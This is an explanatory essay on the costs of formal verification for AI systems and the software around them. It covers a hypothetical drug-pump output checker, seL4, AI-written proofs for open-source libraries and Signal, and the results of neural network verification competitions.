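# Who should pay for formal assurance of AI, and when it is worth the cost

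## What is a formal guarantee for an AI system, and what are its costs?

Formal assurance is mathematical evidence that an AI system, or the software and hardware around it, has a stated property in every case that stated assumptions cover, or that the probability of the property failing is no higher than a proved limit. The techniques come from formal methods, the branch of computer science that specifies and verifies systems mathematically. Chip designers use them routinely, and programmers use them to find bugs and security holes. Most current AI systems learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, which makes it much harder to prove anything about them. Formal assurance takes skilled labour and computing time, and the people it protects are often not the people who would have to buy it. For example, a hospital patient doesn't choose or pay for the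 software inside a drug pump.

In a hypothetical example, a small neural network reads six sensors and sets the rate at which a pump delivers a sedative. Before connecting the pump to a patient, the hospital wants to know that no permitted sensor reading leads to a dose above 15 milligrams an hour. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of clinical trials, describes a pilot of a similar system, in which an 11-kilobyte network set insulin doses for six adults during their daily lives, for a week each.

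### Specification, assumption and proof

A specification is a precise statement of the property to prove. For the pump, it is that d(x) ≤ 15 for every reading x in the permitted set X, where d(x) is the dose in milligrams an hour. The assumptions are what the proof takes for granted, such as that the sensors stay within their rated range and that the motor delivers the rate it is told to. A proof is a chain of logical steps from the assumptions to the specification. Formal verification means proving that a program, circuit or network meets its specification for all permitted inputs. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes a procedure that takes a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property. It outputs yes or no, and a no typically comes with a counterexample, which for the pump would be a reading that leads to an overdose.

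Proofs about real systems can be far too long for anyone to read. A proof checker is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Proofs are much easier to check than to find, and a few hundred lines of code are enough for the checking, according to Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Nobody therefore has to trust a proof's author, which is important now that AI models write so many proofs. Lean, a widely used proof language with its own checker, has a placeholder that lets an author assume a result without proving it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an audit that rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs because they relied on this placeholder. Lean can list every such assumption, so this fault is easy to catch. A wrong specification is not easy to catch because, as the Lean manual warns, the software can establish that a statement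 has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement". If the engineer had typed 150 instead of 15, the checker would still have accepted the proof, even though the property it proved was useless.

Testing, by contrast, runs the system on chosen inputs. If each of the pump's six sensors can report 4,096 values, there are about 4.7 × 10²¹ combinations, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take some 150 million years, so testers try a sample. If 3,000 random readings produce no overdose, testers can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand, but this holds only if readings on the ward follow the same distribution as readings in the test. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, whose safe test miles would be weaker evidence if human drivers began to drive more aggressively around them. Random sampling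 is also a poor guide to what a determined opponent will find. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. A proof covers every input that falls within its assumptions, including those nobody thought to try.

In an audit, people examine records, procedures and installed equipment. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts audits, test results and formal proofs as separate kinds of evidence for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. A proof about the pump's code assumes that the ward is running the version of the software that the maker proved and that staff recalibrate the sensors on schedule, and an auditor could confirm both.

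### Four places to attach a guarantee

The pump's maker could seek a guarantee about the trained network, about the code and hardware that run it, about each output, or about the training procedure. These guarantees differ greatly in price and in what they protect.

A proof about a trained network treats the network's learned numbers as fixed and shows that no permitted input produces a forbidden output. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a US National Science Foundation workshop, gives the example of ACAS Xu, a family of networks that steer unmanned aircraft away from collisions. Another common goal is certified robustness, a guarantee that a network's answer does not change when its input changes by less than a stated amount. These methods work on small networks, but the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) judged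 that they could not feasibly scale to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots.

Formal methods are well suited to code and hardware because these parts are designed to do something definite. The seL4 operating-system kernel is a well-known example. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists properties worth proving about the systems around an AI model, including that an agent can operate only within approved systems and that access controls govern what each process can read or write. For the pump, the equivalent would be that no other program can alter the dose once the network has computed it. Such guarantees often combine different kinds of checks. In the chip project described in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), Lean checked the step from the specification to the generated design files. Automatic equivalence checks covered later steps towards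 the circuit because no general tool existed for importing hardware descriptions into Lean.

An output checker is ordinary software that tests each output of a learned system against a rule before anything uses it. The pump's checker could deliver the network's dose if it lies between 0 and 15, and otherwise deliver a fixed fallback of 2 milligrams an hour and sound an alarm. The proof has two cases: either the dose passed the test, and is at most 15, or the pump delivers 2. The limit therefore holds whatever the network computed, even if its training went badly or someone sabotaged it. It could fail if the programmer had instead written "if the dose is above 15, use the fallback; otherwise deliver it", because computer arithmetic includes a value called "not a number". That comparison is false for this value, so the checker would pass it to the motor. Attempting a proof would reveal this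 error if the proof modelled the machine's arithmetic faithfully.

Robot builders also filter the actions of learned controllers, which they rarely trust unconditionally, as *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) points out. The filter works regardless of how the controller was trained. The same rule can be checked during the drive or before it. In a simple example from *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025), a position p must stay above zero, and a new velocity v is acceptable if p + Tv > 0, where T is the time until the next decision. Software can test each velocity against this formula as the car drives and switch to a fallback controller when one fails. If the network is small enough to analyse, a verification tool can instead prove beforehand that it never outputs a velocity that breaks the rule.

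Other guarantees cover the training procedure. Differential privacy, for example, is a proved limit on how much one person's data can change a computation's published output. Google used it to train the one-billion-parameter language model described in *VaultGemma* (2025), by capping the influence of each training example and adding random noise to the updates. The guarantee applies to single sequences of 1,024 tokens (word fragments), and each repeat of a sequence counts separately, so a fact that appears in many documents has weaker protection. For the pump, such a guarantee would protect the patients whose records were used in training, but not the patient on the pump.

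### What the output checker leaves open

The pump's checker can guarantee that a dose stays within the limit, but not that it is medically right. A dose of 14 passes even if the patient needs 3. To prove the dose right, someone would first have to specify the right dose for every patient in every condition, and no such specification exists. Seshia and colleagues advise engineers to specify the behaviour of the whole system rather than the learned component, because the whole system's behaviour is usually easier to state. The dose limit fits that advice, and it is easy to state partly because it requires so little.

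Hospitals already have experience with checks like this one, on pumps where nurses enter the doses. *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* (Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues, 2026) examined 35,738 infusions given in Bogotá during 2023 and counted 5,589 blocks at a hard limit. The cap for the sedative midazolam was 15 milligrams an hour, and the highest attempt that the pumps blocked was 200. But staff ran 34 percent of the infusions in a basic mode, outside the drug library that holds the limits. A proof that the software enforces its limits would still have been valid for those infusions, but it would not have protected the patients. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* (Melton, Timmons and colleagues, 2019) found 160 attempts above the hard maximum over three years in a Cincinnati neonatal unit, some as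 high as 29 times the limit. The researchers reviewed 20 by hand and judged 15 to be real discrepancies; the other five looked like nurses speeding up the priming of the pump. Staff in that unit bypassed the limits in 11 to 16 percent of infusions, depending on the year. Narváez-Martínez and colleagues also note that a pump working alone cannot detect a change in the patient's condition.

More detailed rules narrow the gap. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a checker for a learned insulin-dosing policy that uses the current glucose level, its trend and the insulin still active in the body. The checker blocks all insulin and forces a rescue meal when glucose is below 70 milligrams per decilitre. Each added rule requires another specification and usually relies on another sensor.

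"Guaranteed Safe AI", a proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, goes much further. It combines a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, with a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects, and a verifier. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to. With a world model of the patient's body, the pump's specification could be about the patient's breathing rather than the dose in milligrams an hour. The proposal allows for error in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in ten thousand for each dosing decision, the guarantee over a thousand decisions is about 90 percent, and few hospitals would accept so weak a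 guarantee against an overdose.

Critics may object that the world is too complex to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a fair point, but making those beliefs explicit does not reduce the cost of building the model. Their sketch of a medical diagnosis system, for example, calls for a model of human physiology and pathology. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that existing methods could not give strong assurances about the behaviour of frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models. It identified a role for formal verification in proving properties of AI-written code and containment measures.

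### Six cost items

The cost of a guarantee has six parts. The table estimates each part for the invented pump and covers both the output checker and a proof about the network itself.

| Cost item | Output checker | Proof about the network |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the specification | One line of logic, plus clinicians' time to choose the limit | The same |
| Modelling the environment | Very little, since the rule applies to any output | A description of all permitted sensor readings |
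| Finding the proof | Two short cases | Specialist tools and computing time, with no certainty of success |
| Checking the proof | Almost nothing | More, as the proof is longer |
| Performance given up | Doses above 15 for the rare patient who needs them | Possibly a smaller or simpler network |
| Repeating the work after each change | Nothing when the maker retrains the network | A new proof after every retraining |

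Writing the specification looks easy here only because the property is so simple. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents produced code, proofs and specifications. Reviews of the specifications found defects, some of them in the published standards. Modelling the environment can be harder still. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone could even define all the relevant variables for a car in rush-hour traffic, and a model broad enough to be safe would produce too many false alarms to be useful.

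*VaultGemma* reports the performance lost by training a model with a formal privacy guarantee. The private model scored 11.2 on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, while Gemma 3, a Google model of the same size trained without the guarantee, scored 39.8. Part of that gap may come from Gemma 3's newer training recipe. Google says private training yields models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. But a check of the private model on about a million training samples detected no memorised text.

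The need to repeat assurance work is the cost that most separates AI from older engineering. Lee and colleagues observe that makers of aircraft software freeze it after certification, whereas AI developers keep retraining and fine-tuning their models, and a supplier may update a model without telling the firms that build on it. Evidence about the old version then no longer applies. The proof for the pump's output checker doesn't have to be redone when the network changes, because it assumes nothing about the network.

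### Why the buyer may not be the one who benefits

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to a decision. If the maker of a drug pump skips a formal proof and an overdose follows, the patient and family bear much of the loss. Unless a court or a contract makes the maker cover that loss, the maker has less reason to spend on safety than the full harm would justify.

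A public good is something that many people can use at once and that is hard to withhold from those who do not pay. A free proof checker is close to a public good, because a second pump maker can use it without limiting the first maker's use. Each maker therefore has a reason to wait for someone else to fund it.

Unequal information means a seller knows more about a product's quality than the buyer does. A hospital that reads "verified" in a brochure cannot easily tell whether the maker proved that the product stays within the dose limit or proved something trivial. If buyers cannot tell good assurance from bad, they will not pay extra for the good kind, and makers have little reason to supply it.

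The NSF workshop report concludes that the AI industry gives safety less priority because the value of safety is hard to monetise, and that this makes safety a suitable subject for government-funded academic research. The report offers no measurements to support this, and many of the participants held government grants for such research.

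## What does it cost to prove software correct, and how much has AI cut the price?

Much of what anyone can prove about an AI system today concerns the ordinary software around the model. For an AI agent that writes and runs programs, the operating system controls which files the agent can open and which other programs it can reach. A proof that the operating system enforces those permissions holds whatever the model does, just as the drug pump's dose limit holds whatever its network computes. The price of proofs about software therefore largely determines how much formal assurance AI developers can afford. Until recently, most of that price went to paying specialists to write proofs by hand, but in 2026 AI models began to do most of that writing.

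### Twenty person-years for 8,700 lines

The usual benchmark for what it cost to prove software correct before AI is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is a very small operating-system core, the only software on the machine that runs with full control of the hardware. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) points out that a single bug there can do arbitrary damage, which is why the seL4 team started with the kernel.

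The team described the kernel at three levels. An abstract specification stated what each operation must do. A more detailed specification, translated automatically from a prototype, fixed the algorithms and data structures. The third level was the C code that runs on the machine. They then proved that each lower level refines the one above it, meaning it can only behave in ways the upper level permits. They worked in Isabelle/HOL, a program in which a person supplies the ideas for a proof and the computer checks every step.

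Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took about 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which about 9 went into reusable tools and libraries and 11 into seL4 itself. The team expected the proof of a second, similar kernel to take only about 6 person-years. Klein and colleagues put the cost at about $362 per line of code, or roughly $3.1 million for 8,700 lines.

By the industry's rule of thumb, traditional high-grade security certification costs $1,000 a line, which would come to $8.7 million for the same kernel. Such certification relies heavily on documents, tests and expert review, and does not normally include a proof that the code matches its specification. On these figures, the proof was cheaper and gave stronger assurance. But the $1,000 figure is rough, and few products go through certification of that grade. A company that doesn't need a certificate would compare the work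 of the proof with the work of building the kernel, and the proof took nine times as much.

*AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) repeats the usual figures for seL4: 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof for each line of C. At 220 working days a year, that is half a day's work per line of C. This overstates the effort spent on the kernel's own proof because it includes building reusable tools. Without them, the figure is a little over a quarter of a day. The lower figure is the fairer comparison for the AI projects of 2026, which inherited their proof languages and libraries from earlier work.

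The quoted figures also exclude later work. By 2014 the team had kept the proofs up to date through almost a decade of changes to the kernel, and the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines. The additions included proofs that the kernel enforces access control and can stop information leaking between programs, and a check that the compiled program matches the C code. These properties matter most to someone who wants to confine an AI agent. The security proofs took much less effort than the original one because they built on the abstract specification instead of the C code. The results still assumed that the hardware, boot code, cache management and some hand-written assembly code were correct.

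### Why effort grows faster than code

The cost per line of proving a small program correct doesn't reliably predict the cost per line for a large one. Much of a proof like seL4's concerns invariants, which are facts that must always stay true, such as that no program can write to the kernel's own memory. The prover has to show that every operation preserves every invariant, so going from ten of each to twenty raises the number of things to prove from 100 to 400. A microkernel is hard to verify for its size because, as Klein and colleagues explain, shrinking it leaves parts that depend heavily on one another.

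Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) found that in seL4 and other Isabelle projects, the length of a proof grew with roughly the square of the size of the statement it proved. If the cost of a whole program grew in the same way, a million-line program would cost about $42 billion instead of $362 million. That is an extreme case, since good engineers divide large programs into parts that they can verify separately. Still, this growth helps explain why, for decades, the famous verified programs were small.

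One way to cut the cost is to write the program in a language designed for proof. Amani, Hixon and colleagues (2016) did this with Cogent, a language for file systems whose compiler produces C code and a proof that the C matches the source. Engineers can then reason about the simpler source. They verified two operations of a file system for flash memory, about 1,350 lines in total, in about nine person-months. That is about 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, compared with about 1.3 for seL4, excluding work on reusable tools. But seL4 is a whole kernel, so part of the gap may come from a difference in difficulty. Cogent also doesn't help with the large amount of existing software written in other languages.

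### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 existing open-source libraries.

The project began with fuzz tests, which many open-source libraries already have. In a fuzz test, a small program called a harness takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library, for example as an image to decode. A separate program, the fuzzer, runs the harness on millions of random or mutated strings and reports any that make it crash. The harness already contains a rough specification, namely that no string of bytes should crash the library. Turning the test into a theorem means proving this for every string up to a maximum length, not just the ones the fuzzer has tried.

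To state the theorem, the researchers had to define a crash mathematically. They used a model of RISC-V, an open processor design, that specifies what each machine instruction does to the processor's memory and registers. They compiled each harness and its library into RISC-V instructions, and Claude then had to prove that the resulting program could never make a memory error on any input below 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 160 million digits, so they could not all be tested. A proof can instead deal with each loop once, using an invariant, which is a condition that holds on every pass.

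Claude completed proofs for 239 entry points, the places where a harness calls into a library. The Russian software-news site OpenNET (2026), in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, gives a total of about 180 million lines of proof, with around 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. A line of C usually becomes several instructions, so relative to program size these proofs are far longer than seL4's, even though they establish much less. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the total at a billion lines. These counts are a poor guide to cost, because no person has to write or read the lines.

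Trying to prove a program correct can expose bugs before any proof is finished, because the attempt fails if a bug breaks the theorem. According to OpenNET, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow, a classic kind of security hole, in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

Two other experiments covered more than crashes. In one, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression method, follows the published standard. In the other, it wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it matched a formal description of Python. The researchers tested the description itself by running 1.7 million random programs in both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95 percent of cases, and the differences were known edge cases.

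The main theorems cover only single-threaded programs. They do not cover libraries that a program loads while running, faults in physical hardware, or code that the harness never reaches. A library that cannot crash may also still give wrong answers. The theorems apply only to the RISC-V version of each program, whereas most servers and desktop computers use x86 processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86, and notes that x86 is notably harder to model than RISC-V. That project used AI models guided by human experts.

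### From tokens to dollars

AI companies charge by the token, so we can roughly estimate the price of one of these proofs from its length, the number of tokens the model writes and reads while producing it, and the price per token. In the estimate below, only the proof's length comes from the project. The token prices are Anthropic's list prices for Claude Opus 4.6, an early 2026 model: $25 per million tokens written and $5 per million read, or $0.50 per million for text the system has recently read and stored. The other entries are assumptions.

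| Step | If the system rereads stored text | If it pays full price to read |
|---|---|---|
| Lines in the finished proof | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Tokens per line (assumed) | 12 | 12 |
| Tokens written for each one kept (assumed) | 10 | 10 |
| Total tokens written | 72 million | 72 million |
| Tokens read for each one written (assumed) | 20 | 20 |
| Total tokens read | 1.44 billion | 1.44 billion |
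| Cost of writing | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| Cost of reading | $720 | $7,200 |
| **Total for one program** | **$2,520** | **$9,000** |

For 239 proofs of this length, the total would be between $0.6 million and $2.2 million. The weakest assumption is that Claude wrote ten tokens for each one it kept. The totals would be ten times as high if it wrote a hundred, and lower if it wrote short scripts that generated much of the proof text. Anthropic's page lists 15 authors, and if each spent three months on the project at $300,000 a year, their salaries would add another $1.1 million.

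The estimate works out to between 14 and 50 cents per machine instruction. If a line of C becomes five instructions, that is between $0.70 and $2.50 a line, against $362 for seL4. But the seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification requires, while most of the 2026 theorems show only that a program does not crash in certain ways. The difference in cost therefore doesn't mean that AI has made proof hundreds of times cheaper.

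Closer comparisons suggest a smaller but still very large saving. Paraskevopoulou had Claude Opus 4.6 prove the correctness of one stage of CertiRocq, a verified compiler. Human experts had earlier spent several months proving a closely related stage correct. The AI-written proof took 94.5 hours, or about 12 working days, and was 6,000 lines long, compared with 4,200 for the human one. A person guided the work but wrote none of the proof. But Claude had the human proof as a template, so its proof relied partly on the experts' earlier work.

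*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports that the cost of assurance fell by a factor of 20 to 40 when AI agents wrote and verified security software in SPARK, a programming language designed for proof. In *CompCert4Lean* (2026), coding agents working in parallel ported CompCert, a verified C compiler, to Lean in six weeks. CompCert's original proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). A port is a favourable case for AI, because CompCert's developers had already settled what to prove and how.

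### Signal's encryption and a one-person chip

The Anthropic project targeted a simple property of each library. Google DeepMind set out to prove something much more demanding about a single program, libsignal, which encrypts messages in the Signal app. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the system DeepMind used.

An AI agent wrote specifications in Lean with guidance from people. A team of other agents then searched for proofs on their own, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's checker confirmed it against the approved specification. The proofs are about machine code for AArch64, the type of processor in most phones. They establish, among other things, that someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages, and that a conversation can become secret again after a break-in. Earlier work proved such properties of protocols on paper,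 but Chaudhuri and colleagues say theirs are the first proofs to connect these properties to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the proofs cover a test program for one-to-one sessions and messages rather than the whole of libsignal.

The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof. (The summary of *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, the company's own announcement (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives the figure as "over three million".) Under the assumptions in the table, and at Anthropic's prices rather than Google's, 6.5 million lines would cost between $27,000 and $98,000. The proofs rely on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model. Lean cannot check that these lines are right, so people have to make sure they are. A specialist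 reading 100 lines an hour would need 260 hours, which at $150 an hour would cost $39,000, so a single careful reading could cost as much as finding the proofs.

People's time was an even larger share of the cost in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, the project in which Lean checked part of the path from a specification to a chip. Its author, Jason Hickey, worked alone on evenings and weekends for five weeks, directing five AI agents through consumer subscriptions. The verified compiler was about 5,000 lines of Lean, and the small operating system and its applications were 11,000. If each agent had needed its own $200-a-month subscription for two months, the AI would have cost $2,000. At 20 hours a week and $150 an hour, Hickey's time would have been worth $15,000.

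Hickey's rate might well be higher, since he spent fifteen years building formal reasoning systems before this project. He presents the result as a demonstration that such work is possible, not as a typical case. The design is modest, and in the first version he submitted for manufacture, only 288 of the 902 flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit) came from designs that Lean had checked. AI agents wrote the rest as ordinary hardware code.

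Hickey also logged 255 errors caught during the mathematical part of the work, including claims that were broader than the evidence and statements that did not mean what they seemed to. Lean's checker rejected every incorrect proof, so the agents' remaining mistakes were in the parts that a proof checker cannot check. Hickey needed further agents, whose job was to attack each design, to find those mistakes.

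### Kleppmann's prediction, a year later

The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (December 2025) that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream. He reasoned that language models are unusually well suited to writing proofs, because a proof checker rejects invalid ones and the model can try again. Cheaper proofs would let people verify more software, and the large volume of AI-written code would give them a reason to. He expected the hard part to become writing the specification, which he thought far quicker than writing a proof by hand.

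His argument about cost has held up well. Within a year, AI agents produced proofs in weeks or months about compiled programs that nobody had designed for verification. His point about the checker has also held up, as Hickey's log illustrates.

Keles, who had made a similar prediction, says that verification has become mainstream, citing the many new verification companies and the interest among leading software developers. This is evidence of attention and investment, but it doesn't show what share of the software people use every day has been formally verified. The best-documented examples come from AI companies with a commercial interest in the result and from specialists like Hickey. If mainstream means that an ordinary software firm buys proofs as routinely as it buys tests, there is little sign of that yet.

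The difficulty has shifted to specifications, as Kleppmann expected. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) say in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck is now specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. They work for a company that sells this kind of expertise, but others report the same experience. Succinct, a company that checked 30 pages of its own mathematics in Lean, reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that the definitions everything else relied on were harder to write than the proofs. This doesn't contradict Kleppmann's view that a specification takes less time than a proof by hand, because the proofs now take so little human time.

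### Which of the six costs fell

Of the six costs in the pump example, the cost of finding the proof has fallen the most, plausibly by a factor of 20 to 40 for tasks similar to ones people have already done. Prices also keep changing. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Claude Opus 5 as cheaper to run than Claude Fable 5 and better at many tasks.

Proving software correct also requires giving up less performance than it used to, at least for ordinary software. The seL4 team had to design their kernel with the proof in mind, and Cogent's users have to write in a special language. The proofs for Signal and the 123 libraries cover compiled code in existing languages, so users don't have to accept a slower or simpler program. Some of the libraries did need bug fixes first.

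Modelling the environment has become cheaper per program where many programs can share a model. All 123 libraries, for example, used a single RISC-V model. Someone still has to build each model and make sure it matches the real processor, and an error in it could undermine every proof that relies on it. For a drug pump or a car, much of the environment is a patient or a road, which a processor model doesn't cover.

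Writing the specification has become cheaper only where a usable one already exists in another form, such as a fuzz test or a published standard. These existing specifications tend to describe simple or well-understood properties. For anything else, people still have to decide what they want, state it precisely and check that the statement means what they intended, and few experts can do this.

Checking the proof still needs no human labour, but it now takes more computing because AI-written proofs are so long. An organisation that wanted to confirm the Anthropic results independently would have to run about 180 million lines through a proof checker.

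The least certain cost is that of repeating the work after each change. A proof about compiled code applies to one exact sequence of instructions, which even a small edit or a new compiler version can change. If a library were released every month and each release needed a new proof from scratch, the estimate in the table would imply a cost of $30,000 to $108,000 a year for one program. Agents should be able to reuse most of the previous proof, which would cut this considerably. The seL4 team kept their proofs current for almost a decade, but the AI-written proofs are only months old, and their maintenance costs will become clear only as the software changes.

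## What does it cost to prove something about a neural network?

Proofs about ordinary software were expensive because people had to write them. For about a decade, programs called verifiers have searched automatically for proofs about neural networks, so these proofs need less labour. The main cost is computing time, and for some networks no realistic amount of it is enough.

### Bounding and splitting

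Each neuron in a network multiplies its inputs by learned numbers, adds the results and applies a simple function to the total. In many of the networks that verifiers handle, that function is the ReLU, which outputs the total if it is positive (the neuron is "on") and zero otherwise (the neuron is "off").

Suppose a tiny version of the drug pump's network takes two sensor readings, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and has two neurons. Neuron 1 computes a − b, neuron 2 computes b − a, and each outputs its result, or zero if the result is negative. The dose is 10 milligrams an hour plus four times each neuron's output. The property to prove is that the dose never exceeds 15 milligrams an hour.

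The verifier starts by bounding each neuron's output. Since a − b lies between −1 and 1, neurons 1 and 2 each output a value between 0 and 1. The highest dose these ranges allow is 10 + 4 + 4 = 18, so the verifier cannot yet prove that the dose stays within the limit. No reading leads to a dose of 18, because the two neurons are never on together, but the separate ranges don't capture this.

The verifier then uses a method called branch and bound, which splits the problem on a neuron whose state the verifier cannot determine. If neuron 1 is on, a is larger than b, so neuron 2 is off and the dose is at most 14. If neuron 1 is off, only neuron 2 can add to the dose, which is again at most 14. Every reading falls into one of these cases, so the proof is complete. If either case had still allowed a dose above 15, the verifier would have split it again.

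The best verifiers bound each neuron's value with a linear formula in the network's inputs instead of a fixed range, which preserves some of the relationships between neurons. They use graphics chips to work on many cases at once. Many also search for a counterexample before attempting a proof, since finding one disproves the property. If the network has few inputs, a verifier can create cases by splitting the range of an input, such as a sensor reading, instead of the state of a neuron.

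### Why the number of cases explodes

Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so k of them can produce 2ᵏ. Twenty undecided neurons can produce about a million cases, which a computer settling a million cases a second would finish in about one second. Forty can produce about a trillion, which would take the same computer 13 days, and sixty could take it more than 36,000 years. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) attributes the limited use of general-purpose solvers on neural networks to this growth.

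*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that deciding whether any input makes a ReLU network violate a given property is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it. But every known method for finding one, or showing that none exists, takes exponential time in the worst case.

Katz and colleagues tried their verifier on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network has 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters (learned numbers), and turns five facts about the two aircraft into advice on which way to turn. With 300 neurons, the number of cases could have 91 digits, but bounding settles most neurons, and the verifier saved time by splitting the others only when necessary. The checks still took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

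The ACAS Xu networks are now easy to verify. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools answered all 186 questions about them. The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, typically took about two seconds for each. Assuming a cloud computer costs $2.50 an hour, the whole set would cost about a dollar, including the program's startup time.

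The 11-kilobyte insulin pump network from the pilot study would probably be easy to verify too. It would hold fewer than 3,000 parameters at four bytes each, and the pump has only six sensors. Proving that the network never exceeds the dose limit might therefore cost cents in computing.

### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

The VNN-COMP competition has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool solves it by proving the property or finding a counterexample. Tools earn 10 points for a right answer and lose 150 for a wrong one. Teams choose among three Amazon cloud machines of equal cost, two of which have a graphics chip. The rules limit each set of questions to six hours in total, although a few sets in 2026 ran longer.

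Seven tools competed in the 2025 neural network verification competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 questions in the main track, or 95 percent of the total. It proved the property in 1,493 cases and found a counterexample in the other 1,082. In 2026, with 13 tools and a larger main track, α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94 percent. The time limits in the 2026 main track added up to 132 hours. At $2.50 an hour, one tool's run would cost at most $330, or about ten cents for each question the winner solved.

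The table shows how the winner did on some of the 2026 question sets.

| Task | Parameters | Numbers in each input | Time limit per question | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Image classification by a small transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
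| Malware classification | 102,000–1.5 million | about 4,000 | about 100 seconds | 150 of 150 |
| Image classification, 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Image classification, large older network (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

The overall percentages are hard to interpret. Sentence classification makes up almost a third of the 2026 questions, and without it the winner's share falls to 91 percent. But the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the two sets of small-image questions, had removed those that a basic method could already answer, so those results understate how the tools would do on typical questions. The team was also free to tune its own tool to such problems.

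The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The VGG-16 network is about 2,000 times the size of the competition's transformers, yet the winner solved every question about VGG-16. In some of those questions only one pixel can change, which leaves few neurons undecided. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder partly because they multiply computed values by one another and use functions that are harder to bound than the ReLU. The ones in the competition have only two or three layers and classify about 60 percent of images correctly. The winner solved 125 of the 200 questions about them in 2025 and 123 in 2026.

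AI has made it much cheaper to build a verifier. Two people at Stony Brook University wrote Vibecheck in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. It came second in 2026, solving 3,108 questions, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. But it uses the same basic method as its rivals, so the number of cases it has to check can also grow very rapidly.

### Wrong verdicts

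Most verifiers report a verdict without producing a proof that a small, separate program could check, so users have to trust the verifier itself, which is complicated software. In the 2026 main track, the fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues say that a longer-term goal is for the tools to produce checkable proofs.

In 2026, a tool called ACT reported that it had proved all 200 transformer questions, while no other tool solved more than 123. Almost none of these questions have a known counterexample, so the competition had little chance of catching a false proof, as the team that proposed them had warned. ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other questions. The year before, a tool called NNV reported 190 proofs on 200 image questions, and the organisers counted 19 of its answers as wrong under a slightly more lenient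 rule for accepting counterexamples. ACT's result may be correct, but it needs independent confirmation before anyone relies on it.

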